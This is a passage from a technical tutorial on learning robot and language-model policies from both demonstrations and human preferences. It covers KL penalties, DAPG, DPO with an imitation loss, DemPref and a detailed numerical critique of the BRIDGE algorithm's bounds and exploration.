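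$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{BC}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi^{*}$. In a task with several steps, the same formula holds at each step if $r(a)$ stands for the expected reward from that action onward, minus the penalties still to come.

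The penalty therefore multiplies the odds between two actions by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. The clone's odds for the handle are 1 to 9. With $\beta=1$, they become 2.72 to 9, and the arm uses the handle 23% of the time. With $\beta=0.25$, they become 54.6 to 9, or 86%. If the clone had never used the handle, the probability of using it would stay at zero for every $\beta$. If the clone had used it 0.1% of the time, the arm would use it only 5% of the time at $\beta=0.25$.

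With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the arm still uses the rim 77% of the time even after a million comparisons show that the handle is better. A smaller $\beta$ makes the arm use the handle more often, but it also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the reward estimate. Suppose the two grips are equally good and the reward model overestimates the handle's reward by 0.5. The handle's share then rises from 10% to 15% at $\beta=1$, but to 45% at $\beta=0.25$. It therefore makes sense to lower $\beta$ as comparisons make the estimate more accurate.

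Instead of penalizing differences from the clone, Macuglia and colleagues limit them. The learner can choose any policy inside a Hellinger ball around the clone, but none outside it, however high the reward. With a radius of 0.3, the arm could use the handle in up to 46% of runs, or in up to 17% if the clone never used it. The radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and comparisons never widen it. If the expert's habit is a mistake, more demonstrations of it therefore restrict the learner more.

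### An added imitation loss

The learner can also keep training on the demonstrations themselves, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{demos}}[\log\pi(a)]$$

For the cup, the best policy uses the handle 32% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and 78% at $\lambda=0.25$. These numbers are similar to those for the KL penalty, but the two methods treat new actions differently. If no demonstration used the handle, the best policy under the imitation loss at $\lambda=0.25$ would still use it 75% of the time, because the loss penalizes the policy for making the expert's actions unlikely. The KL penalty would keep the handle's share at zero, because it penalizes actions that are unlikely under the clone. Even with the imitation loss, however, a learner that starts from the clone may never try the handle.

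The imitation loss applies directly only in states recorded in the demonstrations, whereas the KL penalty applies in every state the new policy visits. This includes states where the clone had no data and its action probabilities are close to guesses.

Rajeswaran and colleagues use a decaying imitation term in their algorithm, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG). It starts from a clone and then updates the policy along

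$$g=\sum_{(s,a)\in\text{own runs}}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)+\sum_{(s,a)\in\text{demos}}\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(0.1\cdot0.95^{k}\cdot A_{\max}\big)$$

where $k$ counts the updates and the advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Ideally, each demonstrated action would carry its own advantage as a weight, but estimating it would take additional runs or further assumptions. DAPG uses $A_{\max}$, the largest advantage in the learner's latest runs. This treats every demonstrated action as equal to the best the learner has recently done, which is reasonable early on and less so once the learner has caught up with the expert. The factor $0.95^k$ halves the demonstrations' weight about every 14 updates.

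Rajeswaran and colleagues tested DAPG on a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 degrees of freedom, using 25 demonstrations per task. The cloned policies usually failed on their own. The table gives the simulated robot time needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | DAPG, reward only for completing the task | No demonstrations, hand-designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move a ball | 5.8 hours | 98 hours |
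| Hammer a nail | 6.1 hours | 50 hours |
| Open a door | 4.7 hours | 16.2 hours |
| Reposition a pen | 3.3 hours | 96 hours |

Without demonstrations, and with a reward only for completion, the learner solved only the pen task, after 322 hours. The pen task also had the largest speedup over training with the hand-designed reward, about 29 times. But its demonstrations came from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, because people found the task hard to demonstrate in virtual reality without a sense of touch. The 3.3 hours of training with demonstrations do not include that earlier training.

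These comparisons don't separate the benefit of the added loss from that of the cloned starting policy. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) reports high success rates on its own tasks both for DAPG and for cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, so a cloned starting policy is sometimes enough without the added loss. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applied DAPG to physical hands, where it also sped up learning. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), DAPG became widely used, although AWAC, an off-policy method, learned faster and from less data in a direct comparison.

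All these DAPG results rely on a task reward. Decaying the demonstrations' weight according to the number of updates is riskier when the reward is learned from comparisons. When DAPG solved the ball task after 52 updates, that weight had fallen to 7% of its initial value. A preference learner could make as many updates after a person had answered only a few questions, when its reward model might still be poor.

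### Imitation under an uncertain reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive an imitation loss from this uncertainty. They study language models trained on a fixed set of comparisons, where an action is a complete response. Their starting point is direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the KL-penalized optimum for the reward:

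$$r(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(a)}+\beta\log Z$$

Here $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before preference training, which corresponds to the clone. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, the term with $Z$ cancels, and one can fit $\pi$ to the answers directly.

In a small example, three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which $a$ was preferred to $b$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when $b$ has probability zero, however the policy divides the rest between $a$ and $c$. A policy that splits its probability evenly between $a$ and $c$, the worst response, therefore fits the data perfectly. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss leads the policy to choose $a$.

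To justify the extra term, Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best against a pessimistic reward model:

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;a^0\sim\pi^{\text{base}}}\big[r(a)-r(a^0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}})+L(r)\Big\}$$

The last term, $L(r)$, is the average log loss on the comparisons, so it is higher for reward models that contradict the answers. Where the answers don't determine the reward, the minimization assigns a low value to the policy's responses. The objective measures rewards relative to a baseline policy $\pi^{\text{base}}$ because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

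Under conditions on the class of reward models, one can swap the maximum and the minimum. For any fixed $r$, the best policy is then the KL-penalized optimum, which contributes $\eta\beta\log Z$. Replacing $r$ by its expression in terms of the policy leaves, up to a constant,

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a^0\sim\pi^{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(a^0)\big]$$

The second term is an ordinary cloning loss on the baseline's responses. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues imitate the preferred responses from the comparison data and use no separate expert demonstrations for this term. The theory permits other baselines, but the guarantee weakens if the comparisons give little information about how the baseline's behavior differs from a good policy's. Expert demonstrations would therefore be a suitable baseline only if people had also compared similar behavior.

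Both terms of the gradient contain $\beta$, so $\eta$ controls their relative strength. The theorem sets $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the relative weight of imitation. The theorem's constants are too large to guide practice, because the bound contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5. The experiments use a fixed $\eta$ of 0.005. With the loss as written, when the model's implied rewards for two responses are equal, the preference term raises the preferred response 100 times as strongly as the imitation term does. The two terms become equally strong once the implied reward gap in favor of the preferred response reaches about 5.3, so imitation mainly affects pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

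Liu and colleagues trained two language models of around 7 billion parameters using DPO, each with and without an added imitation term. GPT-4 preferred responses from the version with the imitation term in 56% of cases for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts per model, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is conclusive by itself. Benchmark scores were also slightly higher with the imitation term for both models. The effect on training was clearer. The probability of the preferred responses fell substantially under plain DPO, and the imitation term prevented much of that fall.

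### Demonstrations as evidence about the reward

Demonstrations can also help the learner estimate what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by looking for a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combine it with comparisons in a method called DemPref. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) develop DemPref further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

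DemPref assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. The demonstrations $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n$ set the initial belief, and each answer updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_0(w)\propto P(w)\,\exp\Big(\beta_D\,w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(\tau_i)\Big),\qquad b_t(w)\propto b_{t-1}(w)\,\Pr(\text{answer}_t\mid w)$$

The parameter $\beta_D$ expresses how reliably the expert acts on their own preferences. At zero, the learner ignores the demonstrations.

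Suppose the person prefers either the rim of the cup (hypothesis A) or the handle (hypothesis B), and the demonstrations favor A by 4 to 1. The person then compares two runs and picks the one with the handle, an answer that has probability 0.3 under A and 0.8 under B. The new odds are $4\times0.3$ to $1\times0.8$, which puts A at 60% and B at 40%. A second such answer lowers A to 36%. The demonstrations contribute a fixed factor of 4, while each new answer multiplies the odds again, so the demonstrations' influence fades without a decay schedule.

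Each further demonstration also multiplies the odds. Three demonstrations that each favor A by 4 to 1 give odds of 64 to 1, and it then takes five such answers to make B more likely, instead of the two needed after one demonstration. If all three contain the same mistake, the extra demonstrations make the learner more confident without correcting it. Halving $\beta_D$ would reduce the odds to 8 to 1.

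Palan and colleagues observed this kind of problem in simulation. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the learner learned the reward weights as well as it did with no demonstration and 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a reaching task with a Fetch robot arm. Three demonstrations worked better than one in the lunar-landing task and, early on, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three worked worse than one but better than none, which the researchers attribute to the lower quality of the reaching demonstrations.

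DemPref's formula for the initial belief leaves out a normalizing constant that depends on $w$. A full model of the expert would divide by this constant, because a feature is only informative if the expert could have made it larger or smaller. Without it, if run time is a feature and every possible run takes at least ten seconds, the formula counts those ten seconds as evidence that the person likes long runs. Later comparisons can correct this error, but it is another reason to keep $\beta_D$ low. Bıyık and colleagues generally set $\beta_D$ to 0.02.

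They also prove that, under DemPref's model of the expert, collecting demonstrations before asking questions is best. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the learner can choose better questions if it already has one. Their selection rule favors questions whose answers the learner can't predict but the person can give easily. Palan and colleagues' earlier rule was based only on how unpredictable the answer was, so it can rate a choice between two identical runs as the best possible question. The newer method also stops asking questions when the expected information doesn't justify the effort of answering.

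In another variant, Palan and colleagues include the demonstration in the question. The person ranks it against two new runs, and the top-ranked run replaces the demonstration in the next question, so a bad demonstration is dropped as soon as the learner produces a better run. In simulation, this variant helped more when the first demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people also trained a physical Fetch arm, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, which used one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged the DemPref robot better at the task ($p=0.02$). With demonstrations alone, the estimated reward often put so much weight on avoiding an obstacle that the arm didn't reach for its goal. People did not find DemPref easier to use, and some complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Many had struggled to steer the arm by keyboard, so the study shows an advantage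 over poor demonstrations. It did not test comparisons alone.

### Training the reward and policy together

Joint training fits one reward model to both data sets. A general form of the objective is

$$\max_r\;\sum_j\log\Pr(\text{answer}_j\mid r)+\lambda\sum_i\log\pi_r(\tau_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ are the demonstrations and $\pi_r$ is the best policy for reward $r$, usually with a KL penalty toward a reference policy. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) takes the joint approach without requiring a reward that is linear in features chosen beforehand. It also points out that DemPref's actively chosen questions are expensive to collect in practice.

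For a single decision, the gradient of the second sum raises the reward of the demonstrated action and lowers the reward of the actions the policy chooses, in proportion to how often it chooses them. Each demonstration therefore works like a comparison that the expert wins against the current policy. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* criticizes methods that only rank demonstrations against one another, because doing so loses information about how the demonstrations compare with other behavior. The joint objective includes such comparisons automatically.

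If the policy follows the KL-penalized formula, one can write the reward in terms of the policy, as in DPO. The joint objective then becomes a DPO loss plus an imitation loss, so adding an imitation term is the same method as training a reward model on both data sets.

The cup example shows how the joint objective resolves a disagreement between demonstrations and preferences. Suppose $\beta=\lambda=1$ and the reference policy uses each grip half the time. Then the probability that $\pi_r$ uses the handle and the probability that a rater prefers it are the same function of the reward gap, so one demonstration counts as much as one answer. If one of ten demonstrations uses the handle and seven of ten answers favor it, the fitted probability of using the handle is 8 out of 20, or 40%. With the same demonstrations and 100 answers, 73 of which favor the handle, it is 74 out of 110, or 67%. If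 the designer instead averages each loss over its own data set before adding the two, the result stays near 42% however many people answer.

The choice of reference policy also changes what the demonstrations imply about the reward. If the reference policy is the clone, it already uses the handle 10% of the time, so a reward gap of zero fits the demonstrations perfectly. The demonstrations then move the estimated gap toward zero and are no longer evidence that the rim is better.

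Joint training can also use a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the expert's behavior from the learner's and whose output serves as a reward. According to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a 2023 method called AILP trains one reward model on both a discriminator loss and a preference loss, which may conflict. If the arm learns to use the handle more often than the expert does, the discriminator can use that difference to identify the arm's runs and score them lower, even though raters prefer them.

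Kim, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, look for all reward functions under which the expert's behavior is nearly optimal, without assuming a formula for how people choose. For a task with finitely many states and actions, linear inequalities describe this set, and comparisons add linear constraints. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so one needs a rule for picking a more useful reward from the set, such as the one under which the expert outperforms a random policy by the most. Kim and colleagues also construct an example in which the usual maximum-likelihood method fails and theirs finds the optimal policy.

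Linear constraints can expose a conflict between demonstrations and preferences that a joint loss would hide by averaging. If an expert who always uses the rim must be optimal, the rim's reward has to be at least as high as the handle's. If the handle won a comparison, its reward has to be at least as high as the rim's, so the two must be equal. If the winner must also lead by some margin, no solution exists. Ordinary noise in the answers can also make the constraints impossible to satisfy. At a reward gap of one unit, 27% of answers contradict the majority, so a practical version has to tolerate some violations.

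### When the signals conflict

How to resolve a conflict between demonstrations and preferences depends on its cause. If the expert used the rim because the controls made the handle hard to reach, the comparisons should take priority. They should also take priority when people are skilled but want the machine to behave differently from themselves. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they do. If the raters were careless, or watched a video that didn't show the spills from the handle grip, the demonstrations deserve more weight.

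None of these methods identifies the cause by itself. A belief of 60 to 40 can result from strong evidence on both sides or from hardly any evidence. The designer can learn more by showing raters a demonstration next to the behavior they seem to prefer and repeating the question. If the demonstration is actually better by one unit, a single answer favors the wrong run 27% of the time, but a majority of 11 independent answers does so only about 5% of the time. A consistent majority against the demonstration therefore makes random error an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that all raters share, such as missing the same spill.

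An incorrect choice model can make an answer that conflicts with the demonstrations seem more conclusive than it is. In the earlier example, the initial belief favors the rim by 4 to 1. If an answer has probability 0.01 under A and 0.99 under B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to 96% after that one answer. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same answer raises it to only 80%. The assumed error rate matters most for answers that seem conclusive, because without it a single accidental answer can outweigh all the demonstrations.

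A missing feature can also create an apparent conflict. If raters care about spills but the features record only speed and grip, the learner may attribute every complaint about a spill to the grip. A designer can check for this by comparing the model's predictions with answers kept out of training. If the model predicts that raters will choose the handle 73% of the time, but they choose it 95% of the time with full cups and 50% with empty ones, the features omit something about the cup's contents.

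## The BRIDGE algorithm and its use of uncertainty

BRIDGE (Bounded Regret with Imitation Data and Guided Exploration) doesn't add an imitation loss to a preference loss. The demonstrations limit which policies the learner may try, and in each round the learner compares the two policies it is most uncertain about. In the version that Macuglia and colleagues analyze, the task has finitely many states and actions, and the algorithm has six steps:

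1. Fit a cloned policy and a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations.
2. Keep only policies within a certain Hellinger distance of the clone.
3. Estimate from the answers so far how much people value each feature of a run.
4. Drop every policy that is confidently worse than another one in the set.
5. Choose the two remaining policies with the greatest uncertainty between them.
6. Run both, ask a person which run was better, and update the dynamics model and the record of comparisons.

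Steps 3 to 6 repeat for $T$ rounds. The algorithm then returns the policy with the highest estimated utility.

### The dynamics model

BRIDGE fits the clone $\pi^{\text{BC}}$ with the log loss and the dynamics model $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood. With finitely many states, fitting the model only requires counting. If the expert tried to move right ten times from some state and succeeded seven times, the model gives that move a 70% chance of success. The learner adds its own runs to the same counts:

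$$\hat P_t(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{N_{\text{off}}(s,a,s')+N_t(s,a,s')}{N_{\text{off}}(s,a)+N_t(s,a)}$$

Here $N_{\text{off}}$ counts events in the demonstrations and $N_t$ counts events in the learner's runs before round $t$. Nine successes in ten more attempts would raise the estimate to 80%.

The model lets the learner predict how a policy would behave without running it. In particular, the learner can calculate the policy's expected features, $\phi^{\hat P}(\pi)$, and its distance from the clone.

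### The ball around the clone

The learner may use only policies in the set

$$\Pi^{\text{off}}=\Big\{\pi:\;H\big(\mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\hat P},\,\mathbb{P}^{\pi^{\text{BC}}}_{\hat P}\big)\le r\Big\}$$

where $r$ is the radius and both policies act under the learned dynamics. If the policies are deterministic, BRIDGE can calculate this distance exactly from the probability that they never disagree during a run. It starts with the probabilities of the starting states. At each step, it removes the probability of all states where the policies disagree and uses the model to move the rest on to the next states. The probability left after $H$ steps is the overlap between the two policies. What a policy does after it has parted from the clone has no effect on the result.

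StarMDP, the smallest of the paper's test environments, shows how much this distance depends on early actions. It has 5 states and 4 actions, and every run lasts 8 steps and begins in the same state. Of the 1,024 deterministic policies, 768 choose a different first action from the clone. Their distance from the clone is 1, the largest possible value, so a ball with any radius below 1 excludes them all, even if another first action would work just as well. If the clone's first action is wrong, the ball also excludes the best policy, and more comparisons cannot restore it.

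### How large the radius has to be

The radius has to be large enough for the ball to contain the expert's policy with probability at least $1-\delta$. Macuglia and colleagues prove that the following value is sufficient:

$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{H\Big(1+\frac{2\alpha}{\gamma_{\min}\sqrt n}\Big)}\right)$$

$$\alpha=\sqrt{4|S|\log(2|A|/\delta)},\qquad \beta=\sqrt{4|S|^2|A|\log(2nH/\delta)}$$

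Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The proof adds up three distances:

- The cloning error is the distance between the expert and the clone under the true dynamics, at most $\alpha/\sqrt n$.
- The model's error on the expert's runs is at most $\beta/\sqrt n$.
- The model's error on the clone's runs is at most $\beta/\sqrt n$ times the square root in the formula.

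The last error can be larger than the one before it because the model learned from the expert's runs. If the clone takes some action in some state twice as often as the expert does, the model's errors there can matter twice as much. To limit the ratio of the clone's frequency to the expert's, the proof assumes that every state-action pair the expert can reach at a given time step has a probability of at least $\gamma_{\min}$ at that step. The ratio is then at most $1+2\alpha/(\gamma_{\min}\sqrt n)$.

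In the earlier walking robot example, this assumption permits only a tiny $\gamma_{\min}$. The robot slips in one run out of 50, and if the slip is equally likely at each of 500 time steps, its probability at any particular step is 0.00004. An engineer also can't determine $\gamma_{\min}$ from the demonstrations, because an event with probability 0.001 is missing from 100 demonstrations about 90% of the time.

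The assumption also covers only situations that the expert sometimes reaches. A clone that makes a mistake can reach situations the expert never does, where the model has no data. The proof takes the largest ratio over the expert's situations and applies it to every situation the clone reaches, so a complete bound would need another term.

The table gives the formula's values for a task of StarMDP's size, with $\delta=0.1$ and an assumed $\gamma_{\min}$ of 0.05. The last column uses the paper's simpler bound for a learner that knows the true dynamics, $r=\sqrt{6|S|\log(|A|/\delta)/n}$.

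| Demonstrations | Radius, learned dynamics | Radius, known dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,600 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 116 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 0.11 |
| 172,000 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 1,600,000 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Two policies can be at most 1 apart, so a radius of 1 or more excludes no policies. With learned dynamics, the radius therefore doesn't restrict the search until there are about 172,000 demonstrations, compared with 111 if the dynamics are known. The theorem uses a constant of 4 in $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the results it builds on give 6, which raises the number to about 264,000. With the constant at 4 and $\gamma_{\min}$ at 0.001 instead of 0.05, the number is about 1.3 million.

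Almost all of the radius comes from errors in the dynamics model. At 172,000 demonstrations, these errors contribute 0.98 and the cloning error contributes 0.02. The model is very accurate with far fewer demonstrations. A deterministic expert uses only one action per state, so 10,000 demonstrations of 8 steps provide about 16,000 observations for each of the five state-action combinations, if the visits are spread evenly. An estimated success probability of 70% is then typically off by about 0.4 percentage points, yet the formula still gives a radius of 5.5. The radius is so large because the bound has to hold for every dynamics model of this size and multiplies the error by a factor that grows with the length of the run.

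### The radius in the experiments

The experiments can't have used this formula. StarMDP had two demonstrations, for which the formula gives a radius in the hundreds even if $\gamma_{\min}$ is 1. In Gridworld, a 4-by-4 grid with 10-step runs, Macuglia and colleagues report that 1,000 demonstrations left 8% of the candidate policies in the ball. The formula gives a radius of more than 25 there, which would have kept all of them in the ball.

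Both implementations compare each candidate's distance with a radius, but their descriptions give neither the radius's value nor a rule for choosing it. The Gridworld figures are also hard to reconcile with a single radius. According to the description of the implementation, fewer than 50 of 500,000 randomly sampled policies (under 0.01%) remained with 10 demonstrations, but 99.9% remained in a separate test with the same number of demonstrations.

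In a further test, the researchers varied the radius on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. With a large radius, BRIDGE performed much like a learner without demonstrations. With a very small one, the ball excluded the best candidates, and more comparisons could not make up for this. The best radius lay in between. The researchers could find it because they knew the true reward and could measure regret. A designer who uses preferences because nobody can write down the reward would have to choose the radius by judgment or ask people to evaluate several versions.

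For Reacher and for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, BRIDGE also uses a different kind of ball. Hellinger distances are hard to compute for continuous actions, so the learner measures the Euclidean distance between a policy's average features and the clone's. The candidates are copies of the clone with random noise added to their network parameters, using small amounts to produce policies near the clone and large amounts to produce worse ones. The theorem's probability guarantee doesn't apply to this ball. Two policies with the same average features have a distance of zero even if they behave quite differently in ways the features don't capture.

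### Estimating what people prefer

As in the Bradley–Terry setting described earlier, the utility of a run is a weighted sum of its features, and the learner estimates the weights $w$. BRIDGE chooses the weights that best fit the answers so far, with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to keep them from growing without limit. If the weight vector is longer than $W$, a maximum the designer sets beforehand, the learner replaces it with one within the limit that fits the answers nearly as well. The final estimate is $w_t^{\text{proj}}$.

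Suppose that runs have two features, and that in each of nine comparisons one run had one unit more of feature 1 and both had the same amount of feature 2. The run with more of feature 1 won seven times. With $\lambda=1$, the estimated weights are 0.80 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The weight for feature 2 is 0 only because of the penalty, since the comparisons contain no information about that feature.

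To keep track of what the comparisons have covered, BRIDGE maintains a data matrix:

$$\overline V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{\ell<t}x_\ell x_\ell^{\top},\qquad x_\ell=\phi^{\hat P}(\pi_\ell^1)-\phi^{\hat P}(\pi_\ell^2)$$

Each $x_\ell$ is the difference between the expected features of the two policies in round $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a new difference $x$ is

$$\lVert x\rVert_{\overline V_t^{-1}}=\sqrt{x^{\top}\,\overline V_t^{-1}x}$$

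In the example, the matrix starts with 1 in both diagonal entries. Each comparison adds 1 to the first entry, so after nine comparisons the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$. A difference of one unit in feature 1 now has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/10}\approx 0.32$, while a difference of one unit in feature 2 still has an uncertainty of 1. Two policies would have to differ by about 3.2 units in feature 1 for their difference to be as uncertain as a one-unit difference in feature 2.

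The matrix records which policies people compared but not how they answered, so the same comparisons leave the same uncertainty whether the answers are unanimous or evenly divided.

### Dropping inferior policies

In each round, BRIDGE narrows the ball to a smaller set $\Pi_t$. A policy $\pi$ stays if, for every other policy $\pi'$ in the ball,

$$\big\langle \phi^{\hat P_t}(\pi)-\phi^{\hat P_t}(\pi'),\,w_t^{\text{proj}}\big\rangle+\gamma_t\,\big\lVert\phi^{\hat P_t}(\pi)-\phi^{\hat P_t}(\pi')\big\rVert_{\overline V_t^{-1}}+\hat B_t(\pi)+\hat B_t(\pi')\;\ge\;0$$

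The first term is the estimated lead of $\pi$ over $\pi'$, which is negative if $\pi$ seems worse. The second is the margin of error for the preference estimate, whose width depends on $\gamma_t$. The bonus $\hat B_t$ is a margin of error for the dynamics model. BRIDGE drops a policy only if it trails another by more than the sum of these margins.

In the example with known dynamics, suppose that $\pi$ has one unit less of feature 1 than $\pi'$, and its estimated lead over $\pi'$ is −0.80. With $\gamma_t=2$, the margin is 0.63, which is too small to cover the 0.80 deficit, so $\pi$ drops out, but with $\gamma_t=3$ the margin is 0.95 and $\pi$ stays. A policy that differs from $\pi'$ only in feature 2 stays in both cases.

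In the theory, $\gamma_t$ is much larger. It is at least

$$\sqrt2\left[4\kappa\left(\sqrt\lambda\,W+\sqrt{\log\tfrac1\delta+2d\log\Big(1+\tfrac{tB^2}{\kappa\lambda d}\Big)}\right)+20BW\sqrt{d\log\tfrac{T(1+2T)}{\delta}}\right]$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $B$ is the largest possible length of a feature vector, and $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The slope matters because an answer reveals little when one run is almost certain to win. If utilities range from −1 to 1, $\kappa$ is about 5.

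With two features, $\delta=0.1$, and $\lambda=B=W=1$, this expression is about 270 after 100 rounds. The margin of error for any two policies is then at least 13 times the largest utility difference their features allow, so the rule cannot drop any policy in the first 100 rounds. It could drop the first one only after roughly 39,000 rounds.

Until BRIDGE drops a policy, the answers don't affect which policies the robot runs. They affect the weight estimate, which BRIDGE uses only to drop policies and to choose the final one. The implementation for Reacher and Ant avoids this problem by treating $\gamma$ as an adjustable setting, where a smaller value drops policies faster. This makes the learner useful within a realistic number of rounds, but the proof no longer guarantees that it keeps the best policy.

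### Choosing the next pair

From the policies that remain, BRIDGE selects the pair

$$(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2)=\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_t}\;\gamma_t\,\big\lVert\phi^{\hat P_t}(\pi)-\phi^{\hat P_t}(\pi')\big\rVert_{\overline V_t^{-1}}+\hat B_t(\pi)+\hat B_t(\pi')$$

Macuglia and colleagues describe the algorithm as combining demonstrations and preferences through an "uncertainty-weighted objective." The weights are the entries of $\overline V_t^{-1}$, which make a difference between two policies count for more if earlier comparisons have seldom covered it. The objective contains no imitation loss or preference loss, so the weights do not set the relative influence of the two signals. Demonstrations affect the objective by restricting $\Pi_t$ and by adding to the counts in the dynamics model. As those counts grow, the bonus shrinks, so more demonstrations reduce the learner's incentive to explore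 the places the expert visited.

In the example, if the bonuses are equal, the next comparison would be about feature 2. The matrix then becomes $\mathrm{diag}(10,2)$, and the uncertainty of a unit difference in feature 2 falls from 1 to 0.71. This is still more than the 0.32 for feature 1, so if all available pairs differ by one unit in one feature, the learner will query feature 2 nine times in total before the two features are equally uncertain.

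Besides collecting information, the rule helps Macuglia and colleagues prove an upper bound on BRIDGE's regret. As long as the best policy remains in $\Pi_t$, and leaving aside the dynamics, the learner is at least as uncertain about the gap between the two chosen policies as about the gap between either of them and the best policy. Each comparison therefore reduces the largest remaining uncertainty.

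The bonus for uncertain dynamics is

$$\hat B_t(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[e_t(s_h,a_h)\big],\qquad e_t(s,a)=2\eta\cdot\min\Big(1,\;2\sqrt{U/M_t(s,a)}\Big)$$

with $\eta=2WB$. Here $M_t(s,a)$ is the number of times that action $a$ has occurred in state $s$, in the demonstrations and the learner's own runs together. The term $U$ grows with the length of the run and slowly with the numbers of states and actions. The learner imagines runs of the policy under its current model, adds up the amount $e_t$ for every action, and takes the average. The amount is larger if that action has been rare in that state. The factor $\eta$ converts errors in the model into the largest errors in utility that they could cause.

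The minimum in the formula makes the bonus uninformative at first. For StarMDP with $\delta=0.1$, an action's contribution stays at its maximum of $2\eta$ until the learner has about 119 observations of it in that state, so an action with 100 observations gets the same bonus as an untried one. Two demonstrations contain 16 actions, and each round adds 16 more. Even if the learner spread its visits evenly over all 20 combinations of state and action, it would need almost 150 rounds to observe each combination 119 times.

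In the experiments on Reacher and Ant, Macuglia and colleagues assumed known dynamics, which removes the bonus. They tried three ways of choosing the pair of policies: the most uncertain pair, a pair chosen by combining estimated advantage with uncertainty, and the policy with the highest estimated utility plus another chosen at random. All three performed similarly, but the last did slightly better, so they used it throughout. The results therefore provide no evidence that seeking out uncertainty helps.

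### Optimism against caution

Both terms of the objective reward the learner for actions whose outcomes it can't predict, which is usually the opposite of what people want in safety-critical tasks. For the walking robot, the demonstrations contain hardly any slips, so the counts for what happens after a slip are low and the bonus is high. If two policies are otherwise alike, BRIDGE favors the one that slips more often, because its runs contain more of these low-count situations.

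If people dislike falls and the features record them, the learner will eventually drop such a policy. But it learns this from people's comparisons of runs, so the robot has to fall in some of those runs. The theoretical version can also take a very long time to drop any policy, as the calculation for $\gamma_t$ showed.

The printed algorithm does not specify whether the robot must physically perform these runs. It draws them from the learned model $\hat P_t$, and a person could watch a simulated fall without any damage to the robot. But simulated runs cannot correct the model that produced them, so updating the counts makes sense only if the runs happen in the real environment. The version for known dynamics draws its runs from the true dynamics.

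To address the concern about risky exploration, Macuglia and colleagues use the ball, which they call a safe set. The ball rules out a completely new way of walking but, as explained earlier, doesn't limit what happens in the runs that change. The theorem guarantees only that the ball contains the expert. A larger radius makes it more certain that the expert is included but also admits more dangerous policies. When the formula gives a radius above 1, the set contains every policy, so the guarantee holds trivially.

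Methods that learn from fixed data are usually cautious about uncertainty. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies* argues that reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in a learned reward, comes from state-action pairs that the dataset doesn't support, and it treats those pairs as unreliable. Liu and colleagues' pessimistic objective similarly uses a low estimate of the reward wherever the comparisons leave it uncertain.

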